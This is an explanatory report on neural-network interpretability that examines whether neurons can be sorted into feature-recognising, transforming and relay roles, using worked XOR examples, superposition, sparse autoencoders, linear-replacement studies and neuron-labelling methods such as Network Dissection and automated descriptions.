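# Telling feature-recognising, transforming and relay neurons apart in neural networks

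## Neurons, features and the three proposed roles

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and each neuron produces a single number. Nobody decides in advance what any neuron is for. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are right, and any division of roles among the neurons is a by-product. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks reach their outputs, have to work out those roles afterwards.

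One way to classify neurons is by the job they do. Some seem to recognise things, such as a curve in a picture or a comma in a sentence. Others seem to compute something new from their inputs, and others may only pass information along. Sorting neurons into these groups is hard, partly because networks are messy and partly because the three descriptions concern different facts about a neuron.

### What a neuron calculates

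A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

For example, a neuron might have weights 0.5, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. On the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the total is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. On the inputs 2, 4 and 1, the total is 1 − 4 + 1 − 1.5 = −3.5, which ReLU turns into 0. ReLU's output is the neuron's activation. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

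The weights work as a template, because the weighted sum, or dot product (w · x), is large when the inputs are high where the weights are positive and low where they are negative. The nonlinear function is just as important, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Without something nonlinear between them, a hundred layers could do no more than one. Every neuron in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined in *Zoom In* (2020), computes a weighted sum and then applies a ReLU.

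### Neurons in a transformer

Current language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between them contain the neurons and work on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

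An MLP neuron therefore has weights on two sides. Its reading weights determine which streams activate it, and its output weights are the vector it adds back. In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, slightly simplified, a plain neuron computes

$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$$

and adds $a \, w_{out}$ to the stream. Here x is the stream (strictly, a rescaled copy of it), b is the bias and σ is the nonlinear function. GPT-2, the family of older language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, uses GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU.

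Suppose the neuron from the example above has output weights (0, 2, −1), and the stream is (2, 1, 3), so that its activation is 1.5. The neuron adds 1.5 times its output weights, or (0, 3, −1.5), to the stream, which becomes (2, 4, 1.5). A real stream has hundreds or tens of thousands of entries, and thousands of neurons in the same layer add to it at once, each in this same way.

Most recent models use a gated neuron instead, a design from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) describes one version, SwiGLU, as the common choice in modern transformers. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, and it multiplies their results after one has passed through a nonlinear function:

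$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \times (w_{in} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The neuron again adds $a \, w_{out}$ to the stream. If the gate product is 2 and the other product is 1.5, the activation $a$ is about 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.6. If the other product is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, so the neuron subtracts the same vector instead of adding it. If the gate product is −6, Swish gives about −0.015, and the neuron adds almost nothing in either case.

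Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that Swish is noticeably negative just below zero (about −0.27 at −1), which flips the sign of the activation, and they found neurons where this matters. Describing what a gated neuron responds to therefore takes two directions, rather than the one needed for a plain neuron, as well as the sign of the response.

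### Clancy's question

In an October 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, Clancy (2023) distinguished three roles for neurons. Some represent patterns or entities in the input, some transform the data so that later layers can separate it more easily, and some only pass information on. He also proposed some ways to measure the difference, mostly based on how close a neuron's output is to a linear function of its inputs.

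The post is not an authoritative source. Clancy wrote that interpretability was not his day job, he reported no experiments, and the one answer he got pointed to research by Chris Olah's group. But his questions anticipated difficulties with sorting neurons by role. He asked what other roles there might be, and what to do with a neuron that has two of them. He also asked about neurons that represent only part of a feature, or that represent something only together with other neurons.

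In this report, a feature is a property of the input, or of the network's intermediate results, that the network represents. Examples include a curve, a comma and the topic of medicine. Writers differ over the exact definition. A network usually represents a feature as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many numbers. When the feature is more strongly present, the numbers contain a larger multiple of that pattern.

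### Three roles and three kinds of fact

A recognising neuron is one whose activation indicates that a particular feature is present. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A researcher can establish this from the text and the activations, without examining the output weights. If someone set those weights to zero, the neuron would still indicate commas as reliably, although nothing later in the network could use its activation.

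A transforming neuron helps compute information that its inputs did not already contain in usable form. Everything a network computes is in a sense implicit in its input, so a reasonable standard for "usable" is that a later neuron can extract the information with one weighted sum. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects *Ireland* in the stream and writes *Dublin*. Unless an earlier layer has already supplied *Dublin*, a later neuron whose reading weights point along the *Dublin* direction can detect it only after this neuron acts. The neuron counts as transforming because of how its output relates to its input. A researcher who looked only at the sentences that activate it would find many mentions of Ireland and classify it as a recogniser of Ireland.

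A relay neuron passes information to later layers essentially unchanged. A clear, though artificial, example is a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on one input, weights of 0 on all the others and no bias. It outputs any positive value of that input unchanged. It is a relay only if a later layer uses its output, so the definition depends on what later layers receive.

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, built a more realistic example. They trained ten tiny networks, each with two hidden neurons, to tell a different handwritten digit from the other nine, and then joined them into a single network with 20 hidden neurons. They therefore knew beforehand which two neurons carried the information about each digit. They use "relay" more broadly than the definition above, to mean a neuron that carries information shared by the input and the output, even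 if it reworks that information heavily. Two hidden neurons that condense 784 pixels into evidence for a 7 are relays in this sense, although they change the information considerably.

The architectures also differ. In Hintze and Adami's network, everything that reaches the output must go through the hidden layer. A transformer has a residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that information stays there until a layer deletes it. That information does not need to pass through the MLP neurons, so relay neurons have much less to do.

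One neuron can meet several of the definitions, because they rest on different facts. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, which makes them recognising neurons. They combine the outputs of simpler detectors for lines and smaller curves, so they also compute something that no single input supplied. Later layers use them to detect circles and spirals. Two researchers could therefore label such a neuron differently and both be right about what they had measured.

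### When one neuron does not match one feature

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, not just one as in the examples so far. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. The images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five features corresponds to 25 possible relations between features. Such neurons seem to be the norm in large language models.

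The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming the corners of a pentagon.

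Rarity matters because features that are present together can interfere with each other, and a network can tolerate the resulting errors only if they seldom happen. In an ideal pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and as −0.81 on the two directions further round. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes all of these false readings. But if two features are present on either side of an absent third, the absent one registers as 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and stays positive after the bias and ReLU, while each of the two real ones drops to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and becomes zero.

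Interference between features is much easier to avoid in higher-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper makes only cautious claims about how far its toy results carry over to full-sized networks. But Olah and colleagues had already seen something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs.

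If features lie along directions that match no single neuron, a researcher can try to find the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained for this purpose on the activations of the first, which stays fixed. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation vector x and computes

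$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^T c$$

where each row of M is one direction in a learned dictionary and c records how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total of the entries in c, so that the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few dictionary entries. Cunningham and colleagues used a dictionary only twice as long as the vector in their main comparison, whereas *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines the dictionary as much larger than the layer. By an automated test, the entries that Cunningham and colleagues found were easier to interpret than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, although the gain was minimal by the final layer. Researchers often call these dictionary entries SAE features, and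 every question about a neuron's role arises for them too.

### The order of work

A researcher has to define a role before assigning it to a neuron, since the *Ireland* neuron's label changes with the definition. The researcher then records the neuron's activations over many inputs and compares them with the feature in question. Next, the researcher examines the weights to see what the neuron can read and what it would write, including on inputs missing from the sample. Neither step shows that the network depends on the neuron, so the researcher intervenes, for instance by ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or a typical value, and looks for the change expected from the label. Finally, the researcher checks whether the neuron also fires for something unrelated and whether its neighbours carry part of the same feature.

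## Whether linearity separates the roles

Clancy guessed in his post that a neuron which represents something in the input produces roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, since it picks out features that are already there. A neuron that transforms the data would have a more complicated, nonlinear relationship with its inputs. A relay neuron would look linear too, but he expected it to depend mainly on one input.

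A network with two hidden neurons is enough to disprove this idea, although one part of it is correct. If the whole idea were right, it would save a great deal of work, because we could use a regression to sort a network's neurons without first knowing which features the network represents.

### The proposed measures

Clancy's main measure was R², which records how well a linear function of the inputs predicts a neuron's activation. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, fits the best linear function and computes

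$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation on input i, $\hat{a}_i$ is the linear prediction and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means that the fit is exact, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time. Clancy took a high score as a sign of a recognising neuron.

He also suggested the Jacobian, which lists how much the activation changes when each input changes slightly. A linear neuron has the same Jacobian everywhere, and a relay neuron's Jacobian has a single nonzero entry. Saliency maps, another of his suggestions, show similar information as a picture.

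Two more measures come from information theory. Entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over the values that the activation takes, measures in bits how unpredictable the activation is. Clancy guessed that transforming neurons have high entropy and recognising neurons low entropy. Mutual information measures, also in bits, how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the input or the correct label. He also listed the eigenvalues of a neuron's weight matrix, but a single neuron has only a vector of reading weights, which has no eigenvalues.

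### A test on XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, recaps the standard example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Two hidden neurons are enough:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

For comparison, add a relay neuron like the one described earlier, r = ReLU(x₁), and suppose that some other part of a larger network uses it. With all four inputs equally likely, the values and scores are:

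| | h₁ | h₂ | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inputs 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R² on x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.5 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The best linear fit to h₂ is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It misses each of the four values by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared distances of the values from their average add up to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67.

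By any ordinary standard, h₂ is the recognising neuron here, because it is on exactly when both inputs are on, while h₁ counts how many inputs are on. But R² classifies h₁ as the recogniser and h₂ as the transformer. Entropy reverses these labels, so Clancy's measures contradict each other even on a network this small.

R² also gives r and h₁ the same perfect score. The Jacobian separates them, since r depends on x₁ alone and h₁ depends equally on both inputs. It is less help with h₂, because it shows the same nonlinearity that R² already detected. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the Jacobian of h₂ is (0, 0) when they add up to less than 1 and (1, 1) when they add up to more.

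A neuron's mutual information with the whole input always equals its entropy, because the input fully determines the activation, so measuring it adds nothing. Mutual information with one feature is more useful, and information-based measures of relaying build on it, but it still doesn't distinguish a count from a detector. Both h₁ and h₂ contain all 0.81 bits of information about whether both inputs are on, since h₁ equals 2 in exactly that case, and even r contains 0.31 bits.

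This applies beyond XOR. A good recogniser has to stay inactive when its feature is absent, even if something similar is present, and that requires a threshold. In the pentagon of overlapping features described earlier, the bias and the ReLU removed the false readings, which no linear neuron could have done. Clancy's intuition has some merit, though, because once a ReLU neuron is on, its activation rises linearly with its inputs. Among images that already contain a curve, a curve detector may therefore look quite linear.

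### What linearity does show

A perfectly linear neuron cannot be a transforming neuron if "usable" means extractable with one weighted sum. If a later neuron can extract something from the linear neuron's output with a weighted sum, it could also extract it from the original inputs with a different weighted sum.

As Ma notes, the positive cases of XOR sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the negative ones. A network with only neurons like h₁ and r would fail however many it had, because sums of linear functions are linear. Adding h₂ makes the problem easy. So h₂ recognises one condition and also helps to compute another, and an R² below 1 doesn't show which label fits it better.

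The inference works only in one direction, and only for exact linearity. A nonlinear neuron might contribute nothing, for instance because its output weights are zero. If a linear fit to a neuron has an R² of 0.95, everything useful in the neuron's output may still lie in the 5% of variance that the fit doesn't explain.

### How the score depends on the data

The neuron h₂ can in fact score 0.95 without any change to its weights. Suppose each input is on with probability p, independently of the other. The R² of h₂ then works out as

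$$R^2 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which is 0.18 when p is 0.1, 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.95 when p is 0.9. In all three cases h₂ detects "both on" without error, and the network needs it to compute XOR. If both inputs instead vary continuously between 0.5 and 1, their sum never falls below 1, the ReLU never cuts anything off, and h₂ scores exactly 1.

How the inputs are coded also matters. If "off" is −1 instead of 0, h₁ outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2, so it now detects "both on" and its score drops to 0.67.

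A neuron's R² also depends on whether it is computed on the inputs to its layer or the inputs to the network. The output y is an exact linear function of the hidden neurons, so its R² is 1 on its own layer's inputs, but it is 0 on the network's inputs. Clancy's post does not specify which he meant, and in a deep network the two scores can differ for almost every neuron. A score on the layer's inputs reflects the neuron's own contribution, whereas a score on the network's inputs also reflects everything that earlier layers did.

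A linear function of 768 inputs has 769 adjustable numbers, so it can generally fit 769 examples perfectly whatever the neuron does, and the score is informative only on examples left out of the fit. When activations are real numbers, their measured entropy also depends on how finely the researcher divides them into bins.

### Neurons that are always on

A ReLU neuron is exactly linear if its total never drops below zero. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) calls such a neuron stably active, and one that always outputs zero stably inactive. Both definitions cover every valid input. For MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a valid input is any 784 numbers between 0 and 1, even if they look nothing like a digit. For later layers, it is any combination of values the earlier layers can produce.

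To check whether a neuron is stable, meaning always on or always off, a researcher can use an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest totals that any valid input produces. Serra and colleagues point out that proving stability is much harder than disproving it. One input that turns the neuron on and another that turns it off are enough to disprove it, but no sample of images can prove it.

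Always-on neurons interest people who want smaller networks, because it is possible to remove some of them without changing the output. Suppose every neuron in a layer is always on. The layer outputs h = Wx + b, and the next layer computes weighted sums Vh + c. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$Vh + c = (VW)x + (Vb + c)$$

so the next layer can read x directly, with weights VW and a new bias, and the layer in between disappears. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call this folding. When only some neurons are always on, their algorithm removes those whose reading weights are combinations of the others'. For example, if three always-on neurons output x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and a later neuron gives the third a weight of 2, the algorithm can delete the third and add 2 to the weights on the first two.

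In the XOR network, h₁ is always on because the inputs are never negative. The network needs h₁ because nothing else carries x₁ + x₂ past the hidden layer. If the output had a direct connection to the inputs, h₁ would be unnecessary, since y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h₂. So although h₁ counts as a recogniser by R², its role is much closer to relaying. A transformer already has such a direct connection in its residual stream.

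How common this is depends on training. Serra and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on MNIST. Under ordinary training, their algorithm removed no neurons, so it found none always off and no always-on ones it could merge. When they added a mild penalty on weight size, which also slightly improved accuracy, the algorithm removed on average 18.6 of 100 neurons from the first hidden layer and 11.1 of 100 from the second. They did not expect to fold a whole layer of a trained network except over a very small range of inputs.

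Looser criteria include more neurons. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons that have similar activations on a batch of sample inputs and switch on and off together on nearly all of those inputs. This introduces a small error and carries no guarantee for inputs outside the sample.

### Why always-on neurons have no individual roles

Linearity causes a deeper problem for labelling. Take a group of always-on neurons with outputs h = Wx + b, which the next layer reads as Vh + c. Choose any invertible matrix M, and replace the group with neurons that output

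$$h' = Mh + s = (MW)x + (Mb + s)$$

where s is a constant large enough to keep every new neuron on. (A suitable s exists as long as the inputs are bounded.) Change the next layer's weights to $VM^{-1}$ and its bias to $c - VM^{-1}s$. The next layer then computes

$$VM^{-1}(Mh + s) + c - VM^{-1}s = Vh + c$$

which is exactly what it computed before. M and its inverse cancel, and the network gives the same output on every valid input.

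By Clancy's criterion, two networks can compute the same function but have different numbers of relays. In the first network, two neurons output x₁ and x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and a later neuron computes 3x₁ + x₂. The first two neurons are textbook relays. In the second network, they are replaced by neurons that output x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ + 1, and the later neuron computes 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 1, which also equals 3x₁ + x₂. Each of the replacement neurons depends on both inputs, so neither is a relay.

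Nothing in the network's behaviour could decide which version has the "real" roles. Only the information that the group passes on together stays fixed. Some compression methods rely on this freedom. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) replaces all the always-on neurons in a layer with a usually much smaller set, one for each neuron in the next layer. None of the new neurons corresponds to an original one.

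A nonlinear activation function limits how neurons can be mixed without changing the network's function. ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, whereas ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, so mixing before the ReLU differs from mixing after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) classifies the matrices whose effect before an activation function can be reproduced by a matrix after it. For a linear unit, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid, as *Relative Representations* (2024) explains, only reordering the neurons and rescaling each one qualify. Rescaling doesn't affect R², but it does affect the Jacobian. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights doubles its Jacobian without changing the network's function.

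This makes h₂ a better candidate for an individual role than h₁, but even nonlinear neurons sometimes have freedom beyond reordering and rescaling. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe several ways this can happen. For instance, if two neurons in neighbouring layers are never on together, the weight between them can change without any effect. They estimated that, among small untrained random networks with 15 inputs and 15 neurons per hidden layer, 66% of those with four layers of weights had no such extra freedom, compared with 5% of those with six. A network can also contain neurons that don't affect its output at all. The experiments in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) include adding such neurons, with arbitrary reading weights and zero output weights.

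### How much nonlinearity transformers use

Neurons in a transformer are rarely linear in this exact sense, because GELU is at least slightly curved everywhere, but whole layers can come close. In the single-author preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured how close they come in six GPT-2 and Pythia language models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

For each MLP layer he collected the inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the best linear function from one to the other, using ridge regression (a linear fit with a small penalty on large weights). He then put that function in place of the layer, left the rest of the model alone and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on other passages. The results for the cheapest and most expensive layers he tested were:

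| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The GPT-2 results are much more striking than the Pythia results. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with under 4% degradation, but his figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this, at least for the few layers he tested in those two models.

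He also trained a simple classifier, or gate, to choose between the original layer and the linear version for each token. Across GPT-2 Medium it sent an average of 40% of tokens to the linear version, and perplexity improved very slightly at four of the 23 layers. The gate was only a little better than chance at identifying which tokens needed the original layer, and it succeeded mostly because few tokens needed it. At layer 12 the median increase in a token's prediction loss was 0.003, but for the worst 5% of tokens it was at least 0.45.

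The title's claim of waste goes further than this evidence supports. Replacing any one of layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, but replacing all four together raised it by 17.9%. After further training on Wikipedia text, the altered model beat the original, which Balogh took as confirmation that the nonlinear layers had been harmful. But the unaltered model improved by 14.8% with further training, slightly more than the 13.5% for the version with four fixed linear layers. Only a version that kept the nonlinear layers available through a gate improved more, by 17.3%, and its perplexity on fiction rose by 19.7%.

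Even if a layer is close to linear, its neurons may not be, because their errors can cancel. For example, if z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear fit to either ReLU(z) or ReLU(−z) has an R² of 0.8, but subtracting the second from the first gives exactly z. Replacing a layer with a linear approximation can also do little harm because the layer adds little to the residual stream, even if the approximation is poor. In both cases, the replacement is a single matrix with no hidden neurons, so it doesn't show what each of the thousands of original neurons was doing.

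The need for nonlinearity also varied with context. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the original layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still seemed to need it, and the linear version did better for 40. An early finding that function words such as "the" needed more nonlinearity did not replicate in the same kind of test.

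The study did not cover gated neurons, which probably behave differently. When the gate product is large, Swish barely changes it, so the activation is roughly the product of two weighted sums, which is a quadratic function of the input. Even a gated neuron that is always on is therefore not linear unless one of the two sums is nearly constant.

Looking at single neurons did not produce clean labels either. In a follow-up on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) sorted tokens by how far the layer's output departed from the best linear fit. One neuron was on for 99.1% of the most linear quarter of tokens but only 26.1% of the most nonlinear 5%, so a researcher who sampled just the first group would take it for an always-on neuron. Neuron 2123, which Balogh called an "exception handler", was on for 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Setting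 it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and the pattern did not reappear in the two larger GPT-2 models he tested. Balogh based his descriptions of the neurons on the tokens that activated them most, and did not validate those descriptions independently. *Darkness Visible* (2026) extends the account to 27 neurons in the same layer and leaves about 3,040 others unexplained.

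## Testing whether a neuron recognises a feature

Linearity cannot show whether a neuron recognises a feature, so researchers compare when the neuron activates with when the feature is present. They run many inputs through the network and use the ones that activate the neuron to form a hypothesis, such as "this neuron detects French text". They then test the hypothesis on new inputs, including some that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. They count how often the neuron activates without the feature and how often it fails to activate when the feature is present.

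The inputs have to be fresh because almost any twenty examples have something in common if one looks for long enough.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings for which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances for which the neuron fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP counts the correct firings, FP the firings without the feature, and FN the misses. The counts below are invented. They describe a supposed French detector on 100,000 fresh tokens, of which 2,000 are French, with two different definitions of "firing":

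| | Activation above 3 | Activation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| French tokens, neuron fires | 380 | 1,600 |
| Other tokens, neuron fires | 20 | 2,400 |
| French tokens, neuron misses | 1,620 | 400 |
| Precision | 95% | 40% |
| Recall | 19% | 80% |

At the higher threshold, 19 out of 20 of the neuron's firings are on French text, but it misses 81% of the French. It might detect only French recipes, or it might be one of several neurons that together cover French. To find out, a researcher would have to read some of the 1,620 misses.

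Later layers receive the activation itself rather than a yes or no, so weak activations can also affect the output. Neither threshold is therefore the right one, and reporting both errors over the whole range is better.

Precision also depends on how common the feature is in the test data. At the lower threshold, the neuron fires on 80% of French tokens and about 2.4% of the others. If half the test tokens were French, the same neuron's precision would be 97% instead of 40%.

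### Why the strongest activations mislead

The quickest way to label a neuron is to look only at the inputs that activate it most. For the invented neuron, the top 50 tokens might all be French. The list would look the same whether recall was 19% or 100%, because it leaves out the French tokens that the neuron doesn't fire on. It would also leave out the 2,400 weaker firings on other text.

Something similar happened with two real neurons in the language model Pythia-6.9B. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, picked two that activate on JavaScript code and used each to rank the functions in a collection of code in several programming languages. The collection contained about 58,000 JavaScript functions, totalling 16 million tokens, and they kept each neuron's highest-ranked functions up to that same total.

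Two neurons looked like JavaScript neurons on the text where the researchers found them. The researchers scored the test results by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). One neuron scored 0.98, and the other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. The second neuron seemed to respond to web programming more generally.

The score of 0.98 is strong evidence because each selection was about as large as the true JavaScript set, so a high score required both few false alarms and few misses. However, the test ranked whole functions instead of single tokens, and it only separated JavaScript from the other languages in that collection.

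### Comparing neurons with labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automated this kind of comparison for image networks. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe how it works. For each neuron, the method marks the image areas where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. A separate segmentation model marks the areas that show a concept, such as a plane or a head. The score is the area that both mark, divided by the area that at least one of them marks:

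$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Both false positives and false negatives lower intersection over union (IoU), so a neuron with low recall scores low even if its precision is high. The invented French neuron would score only 380/2,020, or 0.19, at the higher threshold.

The fixed 1% cut-off causes a different problem because it limits how high a neuron can score on a concept that covers a large area. If sky covers 10% of the total image area, a neuron whose top 1% of activations falls entirely on sky scores only 0.1, even if its weaker activations trace the rest of the sky perfectly. The method can also detect only concepts that the segmentation model can label.

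In a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes, Network Dissection matched many neurons in later layers to whole objects. In a network that generates images, it matched more neurons to parts of objects, such as the tops of chairs.

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing on language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. A k-sparse probe can read only k neurons, so setting k = 1 means looking for the single neuron that best predicts the feature. If a five-neuron probe does much better than a one-neuron probe, the information is probably spread across several neurons.

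Feucht and Bau report that the probes revealed middle-layer neurons that each tracked one feature of the context, such as whether the text was Python code, and early-layer neurons that fired for many unrelated phrases.

Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for neurons, and Network Dissection works in the opposite direction. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* describes this difference with two terms from philosophy, "content" for what the network represents and "vehicle" for the part of the network that represents it. The post points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse the two searches.

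A researcher can also look for the wrong content. Feucht and Bau give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for it, and a larger model might have separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then have lower recall on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

### The tests for curve detectors

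Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 detect curves, and the variety matters more than the number. They began with feature visualisation, a technique that Feucht and Bau trace to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image x and adjusts it to maximise the neuron's activation h, subject to a limit on the image's size:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

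Images optimised to activate the curve detectors reliably contained curves. This is evidence that curves cause the activation and don't just correlate with it, because the procedure adds things to the image only if they raise the activation.

Next, Olah and colleagues looked at photographs that activated the neurons to different degrees. Strong activations came from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones came mostly from less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. The researchers also drew artificial curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected angle and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners, which are the most likely false alarms.

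Gradually rotating a photograph that activated one curve detector made that detector's response fade and the detector for the next angle respond instead. Together, the family of detectors covered all 360 degrees. Each neuron detects curves at only some angles, so it has low recall as a detector of curves in general, and "curves at this angle" is the label that fits it.

The other three arguments concern the weights. The first two are that the neuron's connections from simpler detectors and its connections to later neurons, described earlier, fit the label. The third is that when the researchers set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, it behaved much like the original.

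All these tests did not rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the same neurons. They also take a lot of work. For a neuron that seemed to detect dogs' heads, the test images had to be rendered from a 3D model at different angles, instead of drawn like the artificial curves. The approach is a good example of how to study a few neurons carefully, but it is impractical for all the neurons in a modern language model, which has hundreds of thousands of them.

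### Descriptions written by language models

To label neurons on that scale, researchers use language models to write the descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They built on work by Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2.

For each neuron, one language model (the explainer) reads 10 to 20 of the text excerpts that activate the neuron most and writes 25 candidate descriptions. A second model (the simulator) receives only a description and a new excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the method keeps the highest-scoring description.

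The cost was about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

Scoring matters because the explainer often misses the pattern. For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer generated five candidate descriptions from the neuron's strongest examples. One of them, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, while another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

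The neurons in this model are gated, so Choi and colleagues described the positive and negative activations separately. One neuron was strongly positive on text about the eastern side of a region, such as the eastern Sierra, and strongly negative on text about places in the Pacific Northwest. Examining only its positive or only its negative activations would have missed one of these two patterns.

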